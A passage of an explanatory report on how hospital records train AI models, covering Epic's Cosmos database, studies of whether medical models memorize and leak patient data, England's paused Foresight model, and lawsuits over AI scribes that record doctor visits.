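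It is unclear whether any hospital lets patients refuse Cosmos itself. The closest option is to opt out of Care Everywhere, the network that carries the data. Legacy Health's *Care Everywhere Opt Out/Opt In Request Form* (2025) tells patients that the network shares records for their care and that they may ask to leave it. But the network's rules bar hospitals from using it to request records for research, and Cosmos has separate terms, so a patient who opts out of Care Everywhere cannot assume that she has also opted out of Cosmos.

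Leaving Care Everywhere would be a poor substitute in any case. If Ruth Calder left and then collapsed while visiting another state, the emergency doctors there might not be able to see that she takes a blood thinner. She would have given up that protection to avoid a use of her records that mainly helps other people.

Epic's system could probably accommodate patients who refuse. The rules call for data from all patient encounters but allow exclusions where laws or a hospital's policies require them. Epic also says it can adjust what a hospital sends to comply with state consent rules. A hospital could presumably adopt a policy of leaving out anyone who objects. But the license has no procedure for removing a patient who objects after her record is in the pool.

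### Epic's case for the pool

Epic argues that everyone who contributes also benefits. Participation is free, and Epic's *About Cosmos* says that nobody can buy access to the database. Doctors can use Look-Alikes to find colleagues who have treated patients with similar rare conditions, and Best Care Choices to see how similar patients responded to different treatments. Researchers have published 264 papers using the data.

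One of the first analyses shows why the database's size matters. Tarabichi and colleagues looked for seizures caused by fever in toddlers within ten days of a vaccination. They found 55 among 110,644 children who received a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, and 312 among 1,041,705 who received the version that doesn't cover chickenpox. That is about five cases per 10,000 children compared with three. Earlier research had found a similar difference. A single hospital would see too few cases to detect it.

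Other networks have pooled data for such studies while leaving hospitals with more control. In PCORnet, a national research network, and Mini-Sentinel, a drug-safety program, institutions could contribute part of their data and decide whether to approve each query. Hospitals could therefore refuse studies that their patients might object to, but research is slower when every institution must consider every request. Cosmos avoids this delay by having hospitals agree once to all the uses its rules permit, including Epic's own.

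Epic also says that users cannot export records from the database and that it logs what they do. Epic (2026) states that Curiosity contains no identifiable personal information and that researchers can query it "without being able to extract patient data". The controls on the database cannot establish that the models are safe from extraction, because a model can retain details of its training records even if nobody downloads them. The 78 tasks measured how well Comet predicts illness and hospital visits, not whether it would reproduce a real patient's history.

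## Tests of whether trained models reveal patients

A model trained on patients' records can reveal details about those patients even if nobody can download the records. During training, the model can store details of individual records in its parameters, which researchers call memorization. Someone who enters the start of a record may then get the model to output more of it.

Models may need to memorize some unusual cases to perform as well as possible, according to research cited by Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*. If just one patient in the training data has a certain disease, the model can learn about that disease only from her record.

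Memorization is also hard to detect in medicine. Suppose a model receives the record of the first part of Ruth Calder's hospital stay and predicts a blood thinner. Doctors commonly prescribe one after hip surgery, so a model that had never processed her record might make the same prediction. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 36-year-old with tuberculosis. A model should suggest the disease if given the patient's cough and weight loss. If given only high blood pressure and knee pain, it should not suggest tuberculosis just because the patient's diagnosis was in the training data.

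Researchers mainly use three tests:

- In a reconstruction test, they give the model the beginning of a patient's record and compare its continuation with the real one.
- In a disclosure test, they leave a sensitive diagnosis out of the prompt and check whether the model generates it.
- In membership inference, they already have a record and use the model's output to judge whether it was in the training data. If everyone in the training data had breast cancer, the answer would reveal a diagnosis.

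Each test needs a control group of similar patients whose records the developers left out of training. If the model does equally well on both groups, it is probably relying on general patterns. If it does better on the training patients, it has probably memorized something about them.

### A random label on every record

In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 228,508 patients from MIMIC-IV, a research collection of hospital records. Like Epic's Comet, the model predicts the next event in a coded medical history, but it has 49.5 million parameters, compared with 1 billion in the largest Comet. The researchers tested it early in training, at the point where it best predicted the records of patients left out of training, and at the end.

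In the reconstruction test, the model received up to 400 tokens of a patient's history and predicted the next 100. The test covered 3,000 training patients and 3,000 controls. More history led to better predictions for both groups. With at least 320 tokens of history, the two later versions of the model did 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points better on the training patients than on the controls, a difference of less than one token per patient.

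The disclosure test used 600 patients diagnosed with depression: 300 from the training data and 300 controls the model had not trained on. Each prompt was the shortest opening of a patient's record that matched nobody else in the training data, and it never included the diagnosis. The researchers generated 20 continuations for each patient. Depression appeared slightly less often for the training patients than for the controls, a difference small enough to be chance. It appeared even less often for patients never diagnosed with it, so the prompts probably contained some clues, but these worked just as well for the controls.

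This test could have missed some memorization. The prompts contained little medical information, and in about a third of the records the diagnosis first appeared after the 1,000th token, so some continuations may have ended before reaching it.

To rule out help from medical patterns, the researchers then added a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record and trained a second model on the labeled records. Ruth Calder's label was unrelated to her hip or her drugs, so a model could guess it better than chance only by memorizing the link between her record and her label. Planted information like this is called a canary.

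The table gives results for the best version of each full-sized model, and for a small model that the researchers deliberately overfitted.

| Test | Training patients | Patients left out |
|---|---|---|
| Depression generated, patients with the diagnosis | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| Depression generated, patients without it | 11.0% | 12.0% |
| Random label recovered (0.5 is chance) | 0.549 | 0.500 |
| Random label recovered, overfitted model | 1.000 | 0.500 |

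The label score is the chance that the model gives label A a higher probability for a random patient labeled A than for a random patient labeled B. For training patients, it rose from 0.512 early in training to 0.549 in the best version. The margin of error was about 0.002, so the model had memorized something, but not much. On average, it gave the correct label a probability of 50.4%. It gave a label more than 75% probability for only two of the 228,508 patients, and one of those labels was wrong, so an attacker would have had no way to tell which answers to trust.

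A weak result could also mean that the test was bad at detecting memorization. To check, Stibbe and colleagues trained a model on only 1,000 patients until it fitted their records too closely. It recovered their labels almost perfectly, with more than 75% confidence in the correct label for 979 of them, but did no better than chance on everyone else. The test can therefore detect strong memorization, and the full-sized model had not memorized its patients that strongly.

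This is good evidence about one small model but weaker evidence about Curiosity, because larger models tend to memorize more. The test also used random labels rather than diagnoses, and the model trained on them was a copy made for the test. The copy predicted outcomes such as death and readmission about as well as the original, so it is a reasonable stand-in.

### Sensitive diagnoses in a public model

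In their 2025 audit, Tonekaboni and colleagues examined EHRMamba2, another model trained on MIMIC-IV. They prompted it with parts of patients' records and counted how often it generated diagnoses of infectious disease, substance abuse or mental illness. They flagged a patient if the diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of the simulated histories.

Given only a patient's age, the model flagged nobody. Given the first 50 codes of each record, it flagged 23 patients for infectious disease (41% of them correctly), 162 for substance abuse (58%) and 202 for mental illness (72%). It found only 2% to 11% of the patients who had such diagnoses.

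A correct flag does not prove memorization, since a model may infer the condition from other details in the prompt. One patient flagged for HIV had a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, which is a reasonable clue. An alcohol abuse flag for a 48-year-old was harder to explain, because the prompt mentioned little more than a history of falls and a short emergency visit.

The researchers changed only the patient's age in the prompt to distinguish memorization from inference. If the model had memorized one person, a small change in age should stop it from predicting the diagnosis. In their examples of hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, the predictions stayed similar at nearby ages, which suggests that the model had learned a general pattern. Membership inference also failed to reliably distinguish patients in the training data from others, even with 1,024 tokens of each record.

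### Language models trained on notes

Language models trained on clinical text have revealed much more. Li, Qian and colleagues trained two models with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health for *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025; published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026). They left the identifiers in to measure what the models revealed. After training, one model's first choice of diagnosis was right for 54.8% of new patients, up from 48.6%.

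The researchers then gave that model the opening of each training record and let it continue. Its 10,000 responses contained 3,192 identifiers that also appeared in the original records: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Some of these are less serious because they are doctors' names, which HIPAA lets hospitals keep.

The model copied text much more often when the prompt contained more of the record. Given 50 tokens, perhaps 40 words, it reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens in 2.3% of cases, compared with none before the training. Given 500 tokens, it did so in 28% of cases, but it had already done so in 7% before the training, presumably because notes contain so much standard wording.

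De-identifying the records first would have prevented many of these leaks, though not all. Li and colleagues read 200 responses that overlapped with the original text and found 98 other sensitive details, including histories of drug use and remarks about relatives. They also found 30 identifiers that their detection software had missed, although 23 of these were only the patient's sex, which Safe Harbor allows.

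Later training may not remove what a model has memorized. Li and colleagues tested Meditron, a medical language model, before and after extra training on exam questions. In one comparison, 87% of the passages that either version reproduced were common to both. These passages came from clinical guidelines, which are harmless to repeat, but if a hospital adapts a model trained on another hospital's notes, the adapted model could retain memorized notes in the same way.

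The Yale model had about 160 times as many parameters as the one Stibbe and colleagues tested. It was also trained on fewer patients, and on text instead of codes. Any of these differences could help explain why it leaked more, but the two studies cannot separate their effects. Not all clinical language models leak this much. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) found only slight differences in how a model that answers clinical questions responded to training records and to other records.

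### Scans that come back out

Some hospitals and researchers hope to share artificial scans instead of real ones, since an artificial scan should not show any real patient. Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, using image generators trained on four collections: 242 CT scans of heart arteries, 904 knee MRIs, 1,000 brain MRIs and 10,000 X-rays. They had each generator produce as many images as it had trained on. On average, 37.2% of the training scans reappeared in the output, and 68.7% of the generated images were copies of a real patient's scan.

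A second program found the copies by reducing each scan to a short list of numbers and comparing the lists. This let it recognize a scan that the generator had flipped or rotated. It counted a generated image as a copy if the image was closer to a training scan than 95% of real scans from outside the training set were to their closest matches. Two experts then graded a sample and agreed that most of the images were copies, but many differed in small structures. Of 50 supposed X-ray copies, one expert considered six exact and the other 13.

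These collections are far smaller than I-MED's 30 million studies, and size affects memorization. When the team increased the number of training X-rays from 5,000 to 20,000, the share that the generator memorized fell from about 54% to 18%. But the number of memorized X-rays rose from about 2,700 to 3,500, so more patients were exposed even though the risk to each was lower.

### Who is most exposed

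Patients with unusual records generally face the greatest risk. *Generating multi-pathological and multi-modal images and labels for brain MRI* reports that the tumors in artificial scans resembled real training cases more closely than the healthy tissue did, probably because each tumor has its own shape and position. In the audit of EHRMamba2, Tonekaboni and colleagues prompted the model with diagnoses that occurred only once in the training data. Two of these, sedative dependence and a mild manic episode, led to worrying disclosures, though both diagnoses already imply the sensitive condition the model generated. About 5% of patients in the collection were over 85, so Ruth Calder would be easier than most to identify if her record leaked.

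*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) used chest X-rays to measure the risk to individual patients. The researchers trained 200 classifiers, each on a random half of 10,500 patients. For each patient, they compared the outputs of the 100 classifiers trained on that patient's X-rays with those of the 100 that were not. An attacker who copied this method would need the patient's X-ray and the means to train many similar models.

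Membership inference scored 0.694 against a simple classifier, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.907 against a larger one trained for 30 passes through the data, although the two classifiers were about equally good at diagnosis. The attack scored at least 0.9 individually on 59.6% of patients with the larger classifier, compared with 1.4% with the simple one. Patients with atypical images were more exposed. Exposure depended very little on how clearly the image data revealed a patient's sex, age or race. Small groups can still bear more of the risk, as Knolle and colleagues found in an earlier audit, because the model has fewer similar patients to learn from.

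Memorization can also harm patients when nobody attacks the model. Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models on patients' earlier heart tracings, X-rays or health records, and tested them on the same patients' later ones. When a patient returned with a new condition, models trained on her earlier records were more likely to miss it. If Ruth's normal heart tracings were in the training data, a model might underestimate the probability of her first heart attack. Some predictions changed even when the patient's last training record was more than 25 years old.

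The number of missed diagnoses was modest, and the simulations did not include a doctor checking the results. But Germany already uses a breast-screening model on the population that supplied the model's 1.2 million training images. De-identification makes this problem harder to fix, because a clinic cannot easily tell which returning patients were in the training data.

### What the attacker must already know

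In August 2026, Tonekaboni and colleagues proposed judging leaks on two scales. One measures how much a user must know about a patient to trigger the leak, from nothing to personal details such as a medication list. The other measures what the model reveals, from information that someone could link to a patient with outside help to information that identifies the patient directly.

In one of their scenarios, a company releases a model that generates brain scans. A user asks for an ordinary scan with slight blurring from movement and receives a near copy of a real patient's scan. The user doesn't need to know anything about the patient, so anyone could trigger the leak. But the scan has no name on it, so the user would need other information to link it to someone.

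In another scenario, a hospital buys a note-writing tool for doctors that was trained on discharge summaries still containing names. A doctor begins a line about a cardiology appointment, accepts the suggested ending, and unknowingly puts another patient's name and phone number into the chart. Only a doctor using the tool could cause this leak, but it identifies the other patient immediately.

The scales help compare the experiments. Dar's generators produced copies without being given any information about a patient. Askari and Golnari's attacker needs the patient's own X-ray, and someone who can supply 500 tokens of a Yale patient's record already knows a lot about that patient. The risk therefore depends on who can use the model and what patient information they already have, as with attempts to identify patients in a dataset. The framework does not set a level at which a leak becomes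 unacceptable.

### Defenses and their costs

Models memorize repeated text more easily, so developers can reduce the risk by removing duplicate records. But Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) found in *The mosaic memory of large language models* that standard methods leave slightly altered copies in the data, and that such a copy can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact one. This is a particular problem with hospital notes, because doctors often copy yesterday's note and change a few details.

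Developers can also reduce memorization by training for less time. In the Yale experiment, memorization rose sharply by the third or fourth pass through the records, while diagnosis kept improving until the seventh. Stopping at the seventh pass kept memorization at 7.5%, compared with 11.6% by the tenth, without reducing accuracy. Stopping early enough to prevent most of the memorization would have made the model worse at diagnosis. For image generators, training on flipped and rotated versions of each scan cut the share of memorized X-rays from 32.6% to 5.6% but blurred some details.

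Differential privacy is the only one of these defenses with a mathematical guarantee. During training, the developer limits how much any one record can change the model and adds random noise. Let *S* be any set of models that the training could produce. Training is differentially private if, for every possible record:

*P*(result in *S*, with the record) ≤ *e*^*ε* × *P*(result in *S*, without it) + *δ*

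The same must hold with the two cases reversed. A smaller *ε* (epsilon) means stronger protection, while *δ* (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that Ruth's record was in the training data. Ignoring *δ*, a model with an *ε* of 1 could raise that to at most 73%. With an *ε* of 6, the limit is 99.8%, which guarantees very little, although real attacks usually fall well short of the limit.

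The guarantee also depends on whether it protects each record or each patient. Ruth may have dozens of heart tracings, and protecting each one separately does not hide what they have in common. Knolle and colleagues found that protecting records separately still left many predictions affected by memorization at an *ε* of 1. When they protected each patient as a whole, memorization affected at most two later records in any test. They did this by keeping only one training record per patient, which itself made the models less accurate.

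The amount of accuracy lost to differential privacy varies widely. *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (2025) reports that a model for assigning diagnosis codes scored 0.52 without differential privacy and about 0.26 with an *ε* of 2. At an *ε* of 6, the best method kept 63% of the original performance. *PrivMedChat* (2026) describes a medical chatbot that lost much less. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) found that differential privacy can severely reduce accuracy for small groups, which average scores can mask. The noise that protects a rare patient's record also limits what the model can learn from it, so the patients who most need the protection may get the worst predictions.

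A hospital can avoid some of these drawbacks by keeping the model on its own computers, where it can limit who uses the model and log their queries. But this keeps other hospitals from benefiting, and it would not have prevented the leak in the note-writing scenario. A company that publishes a model's parameters cannot withdraw them if someone later finds a leak. Filters that block suspicious output help only partly because the information remains in the model, and a persistent user may find another way to get it.

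Developers can also test a model before they release it. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (2026) presents a tool that finds copied scans even when the generator has added noise or changed the brightness. Other audits take more computation, because those that use random labels require training a second model and the most precise membership tests require training hundreds of models. A test that finds no leakage covers only the attacks the testers tried, and developers have no agreed standard for how much leakage should stop a release.

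Epic could run reconstruction and disclosure tests on Curiosity without collecting more data, because the patients the Comet team left out of training could serve as controls.

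## Foresight: training on the records of 57 million people in England

Like Epic's Curiosity, Foresight predicts the next event in a patient's coded medical history. Researchers at University College London (UCL) and King's College London trained it on the records of almost everyone in England, inside a computer system controlled by NHS England, the body that runs the country's health service. General practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) had supplied some of those records in 2020 for research on COVID-19. In May 2025, three weeks after the universities announced the model, doctors' leaders complained that nobody had told them about it. NHS England paused the project, and it has not restarted.

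### The model and its data

*Foresight* (2022) describes training the first version of the model on free text in hospital notes from two London NHS trusts and an American collection of intensive care records. Software first picked out the medical terms. The national version uses only coded data. If Ruth Calder had broken her hip in Leeds in 2023, it could have learned from the codes for her fracture, her operation and her drugs, but not from the sentence about her pharmacy.

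NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes training data covering 57 million people and over 10 billion events, of more than 40,000 types, between November 2018 and December 2023. The team's own figures vary. *Foresight* (Ellershaw, 2025), a presentation by one of the UCL researchers, gives about 8 billion events, while *Foresight-SDE*, a poster by Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues, gives 13 billion events from 51 million patients. These sources may describe different versions of the data.

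HDR UK's *CCU078*, the project's entry in a public register, lists 29 datasets that the researchers accessed. Besides the GP records, the datasets cover hospital visits, emergency care, deaths, COVID-19 tests and vaccinations, dispensed medicines, maternity care, mental health services and several national audits of heart treatment. According to Ellershaw's slides, the researchers used eight datasets for the model.

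According to Ellershaw, the team borrowed the architecture of Meta's language model Llama 2 for Foresight but started training from random numbers, as Epic did with Qwen2. DESIblitz's report that Llama 2 powers Foresight could be misread to mean that the team fed medical records to an existing chatbot. Foresight has 243 million parameters, about a quarter as many as the largest Comet. Training took four days on eight graphics processors.

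The researchers hoped to predict hospital admissions, heart attacks and new diagnoses early enough for doctors to prevent some of them. They also wanted to forecast demand for services and simulate clinical trials. National data would help with rare diseases and small ethnic groups, which a single hospital's records cover poorly. To test the model, they planned to predict the risk of about 1,500 diseases in the 30 days after a COVID-19 infection and over all of 2023, and compare the results with those of a simple statistical method.

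### A permission from the pandemic

Each GP practice in England is the data controller for its own patients' records, so a national project normally needs the practices' cooperation. The pandemic led to an exception in 2020, when the NHS began copying GP records into a national collection called GPES Data for Pandemic Planning and Research. medConfidential, the campaign group that had also complained about DeepMind, describes the collection in its complaint *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025) as the full coded history of every patient who had not opted out, for COVID-19 purposes only. Emergency notices relaxed the usual rules on confidential information, but medConfidential says the notices had lapsed by the time Foresight began.

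Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a charity that promotes research on health records, gained access to the collection through its British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, which led a consortium of universities studying heart disease and COVID-19. According to HDR UK, the consortium linked the records of around 54 million people in England, 96% of the population.

Independent advisers reviewed the consortium's overall agreement several times between 2020 and 2022, and a professional advisory group considered it in June 2020 and July 2021, according to *Medical Records*, a health minister's written answer to Parliament (Merron, 2025). But the agreement let the consortium approve individual projects through its own oversight committee, which included someone from the NHS. Merron listed 71 of these projects, and the independent advisers never reviewed them separately. Foresight was approved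 in December 2023, more than two years after the professional group last gave advice.

Foresight was arguably COVID-19 research, because the pandemic disrupted care for almost every illness and a model that covers many illnesses could help measure these indirect effects. Another argument, given in the register, is that the narrow models built in 2020 could not answer new questions, and that a general one might be ready for the next pandemic.

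But the same entry promises "a single model for all diseases in all individuals" and calls the work an example of "UK Sovereign foundation models". King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025), the announcement of 7 May, said the model was "currently restricted to COVID-related research" and that the team was exploring how to widen its scope. A finished model has already learned whatever it can about heart attacks and childbirth, so restricting the questions that researchers may ask it does not settle whether they should have trained a general model on pandemic data.

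The GDPR might allow this, because it does not treat further scientific research as incompatible with the original purpose. But GP leaders thought NHS England might have broken the assurance given to GPs, which was narrower than the GDPR.

### The doctors' complaint

On 29 May 2025 the Joint GP IT Committee, which represents the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners, emailed NHS England to ask it to stop processing the data and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). David Wrigley of the BMA told Pulse, a magazine for GPs, that the doctors had not known that data collected for COVID-19 research was training an AI model. He said patients should not have to worry about their information being "fed to AI models without the full range of safeguards" (Pulse, *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*).

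NHS England replied that patient privacy was central to the project and that it had strict controls. It paused Foresight the same day while its own data protection officer carried out a review. medConfidential objected that NHS England was investigating its own decisions. In July, it sent its complaint about HDR UK and NHS England to the ICO.

NHS England also ended the consortium's power to approve its own projects. In June 2025 NHS England's independent Advisory Group for Data considered the projects that the consortium had approved but not yet started, and declined to support most of them, according to medConfidential, which cites the group's minutes. The researchers revised their applications, and the group then advised that any published results must still "flow from COVID-19 purposes". This is fairly strong evidence that the consortium applied a looser standard than the advisers would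 have, but only indirect evidence about Foresight, which never went to the group.

### The inquiry and the long pause

The ICO has published little about its inquiry. In September 2025 someone asked the ICO for its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight, and it withheld part of the material, according to its log of information requests (*IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025).

medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* gives a detailed account of the ICO's findings. It reports that the ICO decided NHS England was the data controller and HDR UK was not, which removed the basis of the complaint against HDR UK. It also reports that the ICO found the project had not followed NHS England's rules, but accepted that Foresight was COVID-19 research because NHS England had accepted HDR UK's assurance that it was. medConfidential was one of the complainants and is openly hostile to HDR UK. The investigation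 report does not seem to be public, so outsiders cannot check this account against the ICO's own reasons.

In August 2026 the researchers published a paper on the project. According to a passage that medConfidential quotes, they had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full dataset, and had begun to evaluate its predictions. They had not yet asked to take any of those predictions out of NHS England's system when the pause began. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) adds that nobody has submitted the project to the Advisory Group for Data since then.

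More than a year after the announcement, outsiders still do not know how well Foresight predicts anything. Most claims in the 2025 publicity were about what the model "could" do, so they did not require results. NHS England went further in its case study, writing that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits", but it is unclear what evidence it had for this.

In March 2026 the government loosened the restriction on the pandemic records by issuing a direction that allows their use in studies whose participants have consented, such as UK Biobank, which follows half a million volunteers. medConfidential's *Moving Parts* (2026) calls this a broken promise and warns that patients may not believe a similar promise in the next pandemic. However, the volunteers had agreed to take part in research, and UK Biobank had GP records for only 45% of them. The direction does not cover Foresight,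 because the people in its training data have not consented.

GPs' complaint carried weight because of their control over patients' records, and they may also lose some of that control. The Health Bill of May 2026 proposes a single record for each patient across the health service. Ali (2026), a trainee GP, argues in the essay *Data sovereignty and stewardship* that the bill would shift control of the records from clinicians to politicians.

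### Two opt-outs

England has two opt-outs, which patients register separately. A GP data opt-out stops the practice from passing on a patient's records for purposes other than care. The National Data Opt-Out is meant to stop the wider health service from using confidential patient information for research and planning.

| | GP data opt-out | National Data Opt-Out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients, March 2026 | About 2% | About 5% |
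| Rough number, in a population of 57 million | 1.1 million | 2.9 million |
| Effect on Foresight | Kept GP records out of the pandemic collection | None |

The shares come from medConfidential, which also cites polls in which closer to 20% of respondents believed they had opted out. Many people therefore seem to be mistaken about whether they have opted out.

Some of the opt-outs date from 2021, when the government announced a permanent collection of GP records called GP Data for Planning and Research. The plan set off a surge of opt-outs and collapsed within weeks. The pandemic collection, which had a confusingly similar name, continued. Because the permanent collection was never created, researchers who wanted GP records for the whole country had a strong incentive to describe their work as COVID-19 research.

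ZME Science reported that Foresight left out people who had refused to share their GP records, but that this opt-out did not cover data from other sources, such as hospital visits and vaccinations. If Ruth had told her practice in Leeds not to share her records, the hospital's codes for her broken hip could still have reached NHS England's system.

There are two explanations for why the National Data Opt-Out had no effect. medConfidential says the opt-out has an exception for the pandemic, which the group considers legitimate for real pandemic research. That explanation fails if Foresight was not really COVID-19 research. According to a summary by Live Forever Club, the opt-out did not apply because the data did not legally count as personal, which depends on whether the records were anonymous.

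An opt-out registered today would also come too late to affect the versions already trained, because nobody can simply delete one patient's data from a finished model. NHS England could have the model retrained without that patient's records. Training takes four days, so this would be practical occasionally, but not every time somebody opts out.

### Were the records anonymous?

Those involved described the data in different ways, which matters because only anonymous data fall outside data protection law. NHS England called the data "de-identified", which in the Data Protection Act 2018 means personal data that nobody can link to a particular person without further information. Peter Kyle, then the science and technology secretary, called them "anonymised", and the British Heart Foundation's chief medical officer called them "anonymous" in the charity's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified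 patient data to predict healthcare needs*.

According to medConfidential, NHS England's position was that the project involved no personal data, because it had pseudonymized the records and bound the researchers by contract. NHS England told Pulse only that the doctors had asked it to confirm that the project was complying with the GDPR, and that it would review the matter.

The best argument that the data was anonymous is that the researchers worked in a closed system without names or NHS numbers, could not bring in a voter list or search the web for a match, and had agreed not to identify anyone. Under British law, the test is what means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person, so the data might be anonymous for the researchers. Australia's regulator reached a similar conclusion about I-MED's scans.

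NHS England prepared the data and holds the original records. Under the ICO's guidance, which medConfidential quotes, pseudonymized data are still personal data, and anonymizing personal data is itself a form of processing. NHS England therefore had duties under data protection law when it created the dataset, even if the researchers could not have identified any patient. Its register of data uses still labeled many releases as anonymized in line with a 2012 ICO code written for an earlier law.

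A later Court of Appeal ruling, about a cyberattack on the retailer DSG, supports this view. The law firm Bevan Brittan (2026) reports that the court told judges to ask whether the company holding the data can identify people, not whether the attacker can. The case concerned the duty to keep data secure, so it may not decide every question about research. By the same reasoning, though, the Foresight records were personal data for NHS England.

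The records were also detailed enough to identify some people without any key. medConfidential points out that NHS England removed birth dates but left the dates of medical events, so a woman who has had three children would almost certainly have a unique pattern of births, as many women did in the Australian Medicare file. Anyone who recognized such a woman in Foresight's data could have read the rest of her history, because a single code links all her records.

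On balance, the claim that data protection law did not apply looks wrong. medConfidential now says that the ICO, the health department, HDR UK and the researchers all agree the data are personal.

NHS England did not necessarily need every patient's consent, because it could have relied on a task in the public interest and the GDPR's condition for scientific research. It would still have had to tell people what it was doing, respect the limits on how the data could be used and deal with objections. The doctors and medConfidential attacked the project on these points. Pseudonymizing the records did not by itself resolve the GPs' question about what they had agreed to share.

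### What the secure data environment protects

A secure data environment is a controlled computer system where approved users log in to analyze records that they cannot take out. NHS England's version follows the "Five Safes", a checklist covering the people, projects, data, setting and outputs. Researchers who want to publish a table or graph must first submit it to staff, who check that it does not reveal anything about individuals. Amazon Web Services and the software company Databricks supplied the computing power for Foresight, but NHS England says neither could access the data, the model or its outputs.

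Keeping the data in this environment prevents several of the problems in earlier cases. The Royal Free sent identifiable records to DeepMind, and the University of Chicago gave Google a copy of its records, with only a contract to control how Google used them. No such copy of Foresight's data exists outside NHS England's system. The environment also made the pause effective, because NHS England could immediately cut off the researchers' access to the records and the model without having to trust anyone to delete files.

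The environment could not ensure that the project had the right permission. Nobody has reported a leak of patients' data from Foresight, and the whole dispute was about whether the researchers should have been using the GP records for this purpose. The environment also may not have limited each team to the data it needed. medConfidential alleges that any project in the consortium could use all of the consortium's data. The register lists 29 datasets and Ellershaw's slides list eight, which is consistent with that allegation but does not prove it.

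The trained model is harder to check than other outputs, because the checks were not designed for it. A reviewer can remove any count in a table so small that it might point to one person, but nobody can read through 243 million parameters that way. The training data contained more than 30 events for every parameter, so the model is very unlikely to have stored most of them, but it could still have memorized the records of some unusual patients. According to Live Forever Club, the team had not tested for this when it announced the model in 2025. If NHS England restored its access, the team could return to the environment and run the reconstruction and disclosure tests used on other models.

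medConfidential argues that the model should never leave. Researchers can test it inside, work out what it has learned, and publish that as a finding that other people can check, such as that a drug helps a certain group of patients. Luc Rocher, who studied re-identification in incomplete datasets, told New Scientist that models like this "should remain under strict NHS control", according to ZME Science.

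Keeping the model inside the secure data environment would suit some planned uses better than others. A forecast of next winter's hospital admissions is a total for many people, which staff can check and release like any other statistic. A warning that Ruth Calder may soon have a stroke is useful only if it reaches her doctor with her name attached, and the environment is meant to prevent that kind of output. NHS England could run a copy of the model in a separate system for patient care, but it would need a new permission because the pandemic agreement would not cover that use. According to Ellershaw's slides, the model and its predictions are subject to the same agreement as the data.

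## Lawsuits over recorded doctor visits

An ambient scribe is software that records a conversation between clinician and patient and drafts the medical note. Curiosity and Foresight were trained on records that hospitals and family doctors already held. A scribe creates a new kind of record, containing everything said in the exam room, and sends it to a software company.

Since November 2025, patients in California, Pennsylvania and Ohio have sued health systems for using an AI scribe without proper consent. The main suits all concern the scribe made by the Pittsburgh company Abridge. Some patients also allege that Abridge used their conversations to improve its software.

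### From the exam room to the chart

The most detailed public description of how the system works comes from opponents of it. Potter Handy's *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), which a California law firm filed against Sutter Health and MemorialCare, describes these steps:

1. The clinician starts the app on a phone or tablet, and it records the whole conversation.
2. The app sends the audio to servers outside the hospital.
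3. Software there converts the speech into text, and an AI model turns the text into a draft note.
4. The draft note later goes into the patient's electronic health record.

A recorded visit produces a recording, a transcript and a note, but a patient may see only the note in her chart. The complaint alleges that Abridge keeps recordings and transcripts for set periods, and that people may use them for troubleshooting, quality checks or "model improvement". The lawyers make these allegations "upon information and belief", meaning they think the allegations are true but do not yet have proof.

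The recording also contains much more than the doctor's note. If Ruth Calder spent five minutes of a visit talking about her pharmacy and her sister's money troubles, her doctor might leave all of that out of the note, but it would still be in the recording.

A nurse practitioner at Dayton Children's Hospital said the software saves time on typing, makes notes more accurate and improves work-life balance (Van Alstin, 2026, *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*).

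### Agreeing to a recording and agreeing to its reuse

Suppose Ruth's doctor in California asks to use an app that listens to the visit and writes the notes, and Ruth agrees. She has consented to the recording but not to Abridge, the app's maker, using it to improve a product, because nobody mentioned that use or gave her a way to refuse it separately.

CTRC's *Ambient Listening AI Scribe Consent Guide* (2026), written for doctors in California, concentrates on consent to the recording. It states that consent must be explicit but can be verbal, and that everyone in the room must give it. For telephone and video visits, the clinician must ask every time. The guide also recommends explaining the tool in plain language, letting patients refuse without penalty, and stopping at once if they change their minds. It suggests that the doctor write "AI scribe explained; patient verbally consented/declined"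 in the chart, but that note would not show whether the explanation covered any use of the recording by the vendor.

The patients' lawyers argue that verbal consent is not enough. California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act generally requires written authorization before a hospital discloses a patient's medical information. According to the Sutter complaint, the authorization should have named the recipient, the purpose, the information to be disclosed and an end date, and told patients they could revoke it. But the same law allows "certain reasonable and limited uses" of medical information, and a hospital could argue that hiring a contractor to draft notes is one of them. The hospital's argument would be weaker if the contractor also used the conversations for its own product.

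There is little evidence on how many patients agree to be recorded, and none of the hospitals in these suits appears to have published how many patients its clinicians asked or how many refused. The available numbers describe how widely the hospitals used the software. The suit against Sharp HealthCare estimates that the system may have recorded more than 100,000 patients, and about 25% of clinicians at Dayton Children's were using a scribe around May 2025.

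Even a high rate of agreement would be hard to interpret, because a patient who needs a prescription may not want to refuse a tool that her doctor relies on. The choice is harder when the conversation is especially private. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) reports that Kaiser Permanente's clinicians, including mental health providers, can use Abridge, and that patients and practitioners have raised privacy concerns.

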